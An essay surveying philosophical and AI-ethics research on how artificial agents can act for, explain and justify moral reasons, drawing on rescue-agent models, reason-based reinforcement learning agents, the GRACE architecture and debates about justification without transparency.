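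Philosophers call the consideration on which someone acts a *motivating* reason and a fact that favours an act a *normative* reason. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who eats spinach because they believe it is a good source of iron. It isn't, so the belief motivates them but doesn't give them a normative reason. A true belief may also fail to justify an act. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) describes John, who donates blood to find out whether he has caught a blood-borne disease, because the transfusion service will test for it. His plan would work, but it puts patients at risk, and his doctor could run the same test.

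It is debatable whether the rescue agent acts on reasons at all. *Should Care Robots Answer?* treats a robot's decision structures as functional equivalents of reasons, because they guide its actions and people can cite them in explanations, although they involve no reflective judgement. Baum and colleagues similarly count information as a motivating reason if it plays the right role in determining a system's output. In this loose sense, the rescue agent acts on *Q*, its estimate of the value of helping. Suppose the gain from a rescue fell this morning from 3 to 0.5. *Q* is still 0.5, so the agent still helps with a probability of 0.88. Its weight and past payoffs explain this probability, but its estimate is out of date. The only thing that now favours helping is a gain of 0.5, which is less than the cost.

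The woman on the beach did the right thing for a poor reason, so "was that right?" can be a question about the act or about the person's response to the situation. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, illustrate this distinction with two people who donate the same amount to Doctors Without Borders, one because people are dying and the other because most of the doctors have brown eyes. Only the first responds correctly to the situation. They also point out that goodness, unlike rightness, comes in degrees. Anyone who justifies a choice should therefore state whether they mean that it was permissible, obligatory, or only better than the alternative.

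### What a justification needs

According to Knoks and Slavkovik, any sensible description of a moral choice includes a standard for the available acts or their results, and separates the features that matter from those that don't. Justifying a choice also requires showing that it meets the standard. The standard itself needs an argument, because otherwise people could justify anything by picking a convenient standard. For example, the agent with *w* = 0 does very well by the standard "avoid losses for other people's sake".

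We can illustrate this by judging the rescue agent under two moral views. Under an impartial view, everyone's welfare counts equally, so the agent must help whenever the other person gains more than the agent loses. Under a more permissive view, the agent may count its own losses at up to twice their size, so it must help only if the other person gains more than twice what the agent loses. Otherwise, it may either help or not. The last column of the table gives the chance that the agent with *w* = 0.5 helps after relearning.

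| Gain to the other person, at a cost of 1 | Impartial view | Permissive view | Chance of helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Must help | Must help | 0.88 |
| 1.5 | Must help | May do either | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | Must not help | May do either | 0.05 |

With *w* = 0.5, the agent leans towards helping exactly when the gain is more than twice the cost. This is the lowest weight the permissive view allows, while the impartial view requires *w* = 1. On both views, the agent was still right to help the stranger.

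They also agree that the agent should have helped the man it ignored an hour earlier because of an unlucky random draw, since he would have gained 3. Even if the agent's makers prove that 0.5 is an acceptable weight, they haven't justified ignoring him. The agent's choice rule makes it ignore one such person in eight. With *w* = 1 and the same *b*, *Q* would settle at 2 and the agent would ignore about one in 3,000.

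The argument for the impartial view is that drowning is equally bad whoever drowns. The usual argument for the permissive view is that people have lives and projects of their own, and would have to give up most of them if they counted every stranger's welfare equally. That argument works well for a swimmer who won't take a large risk for a small benefit to somebody else, but poorly for a robot, because the robot has no life of its own to protect. If the cost of 1 is really a repair bill, the makers would have to argue that the owner may count that bill double against a stranger's safety.

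The makers might instead say that 0.5 came from a survey of users. Babic and colleagues object to settling moral questions by survey, and criticise the Moral Machine, a project that asked people whom a self-driving car should save. They argue that slavery was wrong however many people supported it. They would use a survey only as one input to reflective equilibrium, a method popularised by the philosopher John Rawls, in which people adjust their principles and intuitions until the two fit together. The objection seems sound, but a developer still has to choose a number, and reflective equilibrium might support several different weights.

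### Whether a justification can do without an explanation

Babic and colleagues think that people affected by an automated decision have a right to a justification, and that an explanation of the mechanism is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. People trust paracetamol because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them, although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain. To show that an explanation isn't sufficient, Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, open program that ranks patients for organ transplants by fair criteria, except that it lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. Patients who understood this program would trust it less.

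The paracetamol example is persuasive for systems tested thoroughly in the conditions where people will use them. The sports car example also supports the other side, because the patients discovered the fault by looking inside the system. Babic and colleagues acknowledge in a note that understanding a system can be enough to make people distrust it. A check that can reveal such a fault is valuable even if passing it doesn't earn trust.

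The paper's main analogy is with appeal courts. An appeal judge asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, and doesn't investigate whether the trial judge, as a former prosecutor, secretly favours the police. The paper allows an exception for bribery. Evidence that the trial judge took money would matter to the appeal court, however good the written opinion is.

A bolder position is that a good justification makes transparency unnecessary. Suppose a coastguard program recommends sending the only boat to one of two swimmers. It relies on proxies, such as which phone network carried the emergency call, because these happen to correlate with distance and water temperature. Seeing the proxies would not help the duty officer much in judging whether the recommendation is right. So a second program writes an argument for it, such as that the chosen swimmer is in colder water and has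 less time. The officer can check this argument against the charts, even if the first program reached its recommendation in an unrelated way.

On this view, justifications also serve the other purposes for which people want transparency. To contest a decision, a caller has to show that it failed a proper standard, and the phone network is irrelevant to that. The officer can catch bad recommendations more easily, because an argument for a wrong answer must contain a mistake. The public can then trust the officer, who understands why the decision is right and can take responsibility for it.

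Fairness is harder to show. Suppose the program sends the boat up to 5 km for callers from one town but only 4 km for callers from another. "At 4.5 km, she was too far out" may sound reasonable by itself. Defenders of the bolder position reply that auditors can find the two limits by comparing the arguments across many cases, as they would with human officers. They add that reading the code wouldn't settle the matter, because a fair program might have a good reason to treat the towns differently, such as stronger currents. This is a good reply if the second program's arguments are always about distance, but if it produces a different respectable argument for each caller, the auditors have no limits to compare.

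### When one has to know what produced the decision

The strongest reply is that one often can't judge a decision without knowing what produced it, partly because some standards apply to how a decision is made. Babic and colleagues discuss Tom, a patient whom a program has placed low in a queue for kidneys. They would assess his place partly by costs and benefits, such as how much he needs a kidney and how long he would probably live with one. But they suggest that we may also insist that race should never enter into the decision, whatever the consequences. To show that the queue meets this second standard, someone has to find out what the program used to rank the patients, because the order alone doesn't reveal that.

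Judging a choice by its results can still require examining how it was made. In another of the paper's cases, doctors in a flu outbreak decide to treat the sickest patients first, then find that they have refused Black patients four times as often as White ones. The policy may be justified if the White patients really were sicker, but it may not be if the measure of sickness missed illness in Black patients. The refusal rates are the same either way, so somebody has to examine how the measure works.

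Baum and colleagues make a related argument about a person who has to act on a program's advice. Herbert, a personnel manager, thinks April, a Black applicant, is among the best three candidates. She has relevant experience, excellent grades from Yale and a useful foreign language. A hiring program with a good reputation leaves her out of its top three. It may be biased, or it may have detected that people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so his decision will be arbitrary whether he keeps or drops her. They conclude that he isn't morally responsible for it, because responsibility requires being in a position to know what one is doing, and he can't know whether he is discriminating against April.

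If Herbert learns the program's reasons, he can work out where he disagrees with it. He may dispute a fact, such as how much experience April has, or how a fact bears on the decision. In one version of the story, April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university. The program treats the bribe as cancelling the value of her degree and as a sign of poor integrity. Herbert, who has few scruples, agrees about the degree but thinks the bribe shows that she comes from a rich and well-connected family. A counterfactual explanation, such as "without the bribe, the program would have recommended her", wouldn't tell him which of these roles the bribe played.

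A defender of the bolder position could answer that Herbert only needs a good argument against hiring April, such as "people like her leave within a year", which he can check against staff records. That works when he can check everything. But the program's advice gave him a reason to doubt himself only because the process that produced the ranking is usually right, and that record doesn't show that an argument written afterwards by another program is reliable. If Herbert finds a flaw in that argument, he has learned little about whether the ranking was wrong.

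### How deep the explanation has to go

People can know what produced a decision without knowing every weight in a network. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires is often enough for people to assess whether a decision was justified. If a city council bans tall buildings, residents want to know that it believed the ban would protect the parks and that it wanted to protect them, rather than how the councillors' brains produced the decision.

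According to Zerilli, such an explanation must be short enough to grasp and predict the system's behaviour clearly better than chance, but it can idealise the process. For example, one image classifier labelled animals as wolves when there was snow in the picture, because most wolves in its training images had stood in snow. The explanation "It believes that snow indicates a wolf" leaves out the network's layers, but it is enough for someone to reject the classification.

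Zerilli also argues that the explanations we accept from people should normally be enough for machines, because machines increasingly take over decisions from people, whose brains are just as hard to inspect. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* replies that human decisions are less opaque, because we know a great deal about the social norms behind them. This knowledge helps us understand a decision even when the person who made it can't explain it.

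In the rescue model, an agent with *w* = 0.4 and *b* = 10 and one with *w* = 0.5 and *b* = 4 both help 88% of the time at the usual payoffs. The explanation "It believes that helping is worthwhile and wants to do what is worthwhile" is short and predicts both agents equally well. But the permissive view allows a weight of 0.5 and not 0.4. If the gain falls to 2.2, which is still more than twice the cost, the agent must help. After relearning, the agent with *w* = 0.5 helps 60% of the time and the other only 23%. So an explanation has to predict well in the situations where the standard separates acceptable agents from unacceptable ones, and those situations may not occur at the usual payoffs.

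This matters less for a single act. Comparing the gain with the loss is enough to show that both agents were right to rescue a person who stood to gain 3. But an owner deciding whether to keep one of them in service needs to know the weight it uses, or at least how it behaves when the gain is smaller.

Zerilli accepts that deeper explanations are sometimes necessary, for instance when a system malfunctions or finds a correlation that people can't interpret. One program found that pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to recover, probably because hospitals treat them more aggressively. A doctor who knew only that the program "believed" asthma to be a good sign might send those patients home. Zerilli also concedes that belief-desire explanations merely "purport to justify" a decision. To judge the decision, people must already know the field's standards, such as what counts as fair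 sentencing or prudent lending.

### Building reasons into an agent

Some researchers want agents that can justify their own choices. In *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, Langley (2019) says an agent has explainable agency if it can give the reasons for its activities on request, and normative agency if it follows the norms of its society as far as possible. It has justified agency if it follows those norms and explains its activities in terms of them. In Langley's example, a driver takes a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital, running red lights and even driving on the pavement, while taking care not to hit anyone. Afterwards the driver explains that saving a life mattered more than obeying traffic laws.

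Langley requires the explanation to give real insight into the decision, which rules out plausible stories made up afterwards. He hypothesizes that an agent with the first two abilities needs nothing more to have the third. To test this, researchers could add the first two abilities separately to an agent in a driving simulator, then combine them and see whether the agent gives acceptable explanations. A good result would not show that the agent's norms were good. In a slave-owning society, a robot that returned runaways to their owners and cited the law would have justified agency in Langley's sense.

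In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) designed a learning agent that can take only actions supported by the reasons it recognises. The agent must carry a package across a narrow bridge in a simple grid world. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless someone pulls them out in time. If the agent steps onto a bridge square where somebody is standing, it pushes them into the water. The agent's reasons are rules, such as "if someone is on the bridge, wait" and "if someone is drowning, rescue them", and it can rank one rule above another.

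At each step, the program lists the morally relevant facts and the rules they trigger. If no move satisfies all these rules, it drops any rule that conflicts with a higher-ranked one. When two conflicting rules have no ranking, it picks one at random. It then blocks every move that doesn't fit the remaining rules, and the agent chooses among the permitted moves using what it has learned about delivering packages. This agent's log could include the fact that determined the choice, whereas Stenseke's island agents had only a courage value that rose and fell with experience.

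A *moral judge*, who may be a person or another program, corrects the agent's mistakes. Suppose someone is drowning, another person on the bridge blocks the agent's way, and the agent waits because it has no ranking of its rules. The judge tells it that it should have rescued the first person because they were drowning. The agent adds that rule if it doesn't already have it, and ranks it above the rule it followed. Next time it will go to the rescue, even if it has to push the other person off the bridge.

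A single correction therefore affects many situations. If the only facts on the list are that someone is drowning and someone is on the bridge, the agent will behave the same way whether one person or five are on the bridge. Designers can add more detailed facts, but they have to think of them first. If a second judge disagreed with the first, the agent would have each rule ranked above the other. The 2024 paper leaves handling inconsistent feedback and evaluating the whole design to future work.

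This work has at least two successors. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) counts such an agent's actions as morally justifiable only if its reasoning is sound, meaning that it has a comprehensive set of normative reasons and a plausible ranking of them. People who can see these reasons can judge the agent's actions and correct its ranking. The requirement is sensible, but someone other than the agent has to decide which rankings are plausible.

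*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to AI agents of almost any design, including ones built on language models. GRACE has three parts. The first works out which general types of action are permissible, such as "assess the risk of self-harm". The second contains the original agent and chooses the most useful specific action of a permitted type. The third is a guard that blocks anything else. An adviser, which can be a user, an expert committee or a set of publicly agreed principles, has the final say on moral questions. In the paper's example of an AI therapist, the adviser might tell the system that keeping a conversation confidential was wrong because the patient was in danger, and what it should have done instead. Jahn and colleagues report two proof-of-concept implementations and leave a fuller empirical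 evaluation for later.

### Testing for the right reason from outside

Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, looked for moral motives without examining the agent's internal workings. They compare this to judging a charity volunteer who may only want to impress a date. If the volunteer stays after the date goes home, they probably had a better motive. The paper suggests that people who help for moral reasons should keep helping even as they have to give up more to do it.

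In their simulation, a tall agent can pick any fruit, while a short agent can eat only yellow fruit and can't reach the trees. The tall agent loses time whenever it fetches fruit for the short one, and the researchers increased that loss by widening a desert between the yellow fruit and the red. They trained three tall agents, each with a penalty for being ahead of its partner. The penalty subtracted 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 times the agent's lead from its reward.

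As the desert widened, the agent with 0.75 consistently helped more than the one with 0.5, while the one with 0.25 stopped helping altogether. Mao and colleagues say they can't yet conclude anything about moral cognition. An agent may keep helping simply because it is inflexible, so they would also need to show that it responds to rising costs when nobody else's welfare is at stake. They doubt that their agents would detect the short agent's absence.

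The control experiment would help to identify the motive but wouldn't show that the behaviour was right. In the rescue model, with a gain of 3, an agent that gives weight *w* to others stops leaning towards helping when the cost reaches 3*w*, which is 1.5 for *w* = 0.5 and 6 for *w* = 2. The second agent is much less sensitive to cost, but under the impartial view it should stop at 3, because beyond that each rescue does more harm than good. A test of rising costs can measure how much weight an agent gives to others, but whether that weight is too low or too high depends on the standard used to judge it.

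### Reporting a standard and defending it

When the bridge agent reports that it went to the rescue because someone was drowning, its report can be faithful and give a reason without showing that the choice was right. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues distinguish actions justified by the reasons an agent has from actions justified by the reasons there really are. Their design limits the agent to the first kind of justification. If a callous judge taught it to rank "if you are carrying a package, deliver it" above rescuing people, then leaving someone to drown in order to make a delivery would still be justified by the reasons the agent has.

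*Argumentation and explanation in the law* distinguishes justifying a decision from explaining it by whether the person giving the reasons endorses them or merely attributes them to the decider. This describes well how a developer and a critic can read the same log differently. But endorsement can't be what makes a choice right, since the callous judge would endorse the agent's choices too.

Such an agent supplies a standard and shows that its choice met it, but the argument for the standard has to come from elsewhere. Knoks and Slavkovik likewise doubt that following norms someone has stipulated to be moral is obviously the same as being moral. A language model could write an argument for its own standard, but Babic and colleagues are sceptical about automating this step, because the facts a model trains on can't determine which principle we should adopt. Still, whether an argument is sound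 doesn't depend on who writes it, and the people who deploy the agent can read the argument, decide whether they accept it and answer for that decision.

The bridge agent's designers find it intuitively convincing that an agent whose example rules rank rescuing above waiting has good reasons for what it does. But the person it pushes off the bridge lands in the water and may drown too. The ranking is easier to defend if the agent can pull out both people in time, which depends on how quickly people drown and how far apart the two are. Neither fact appears in the agent's rules, so it can't cite them when asked why it pushed a person into the water.
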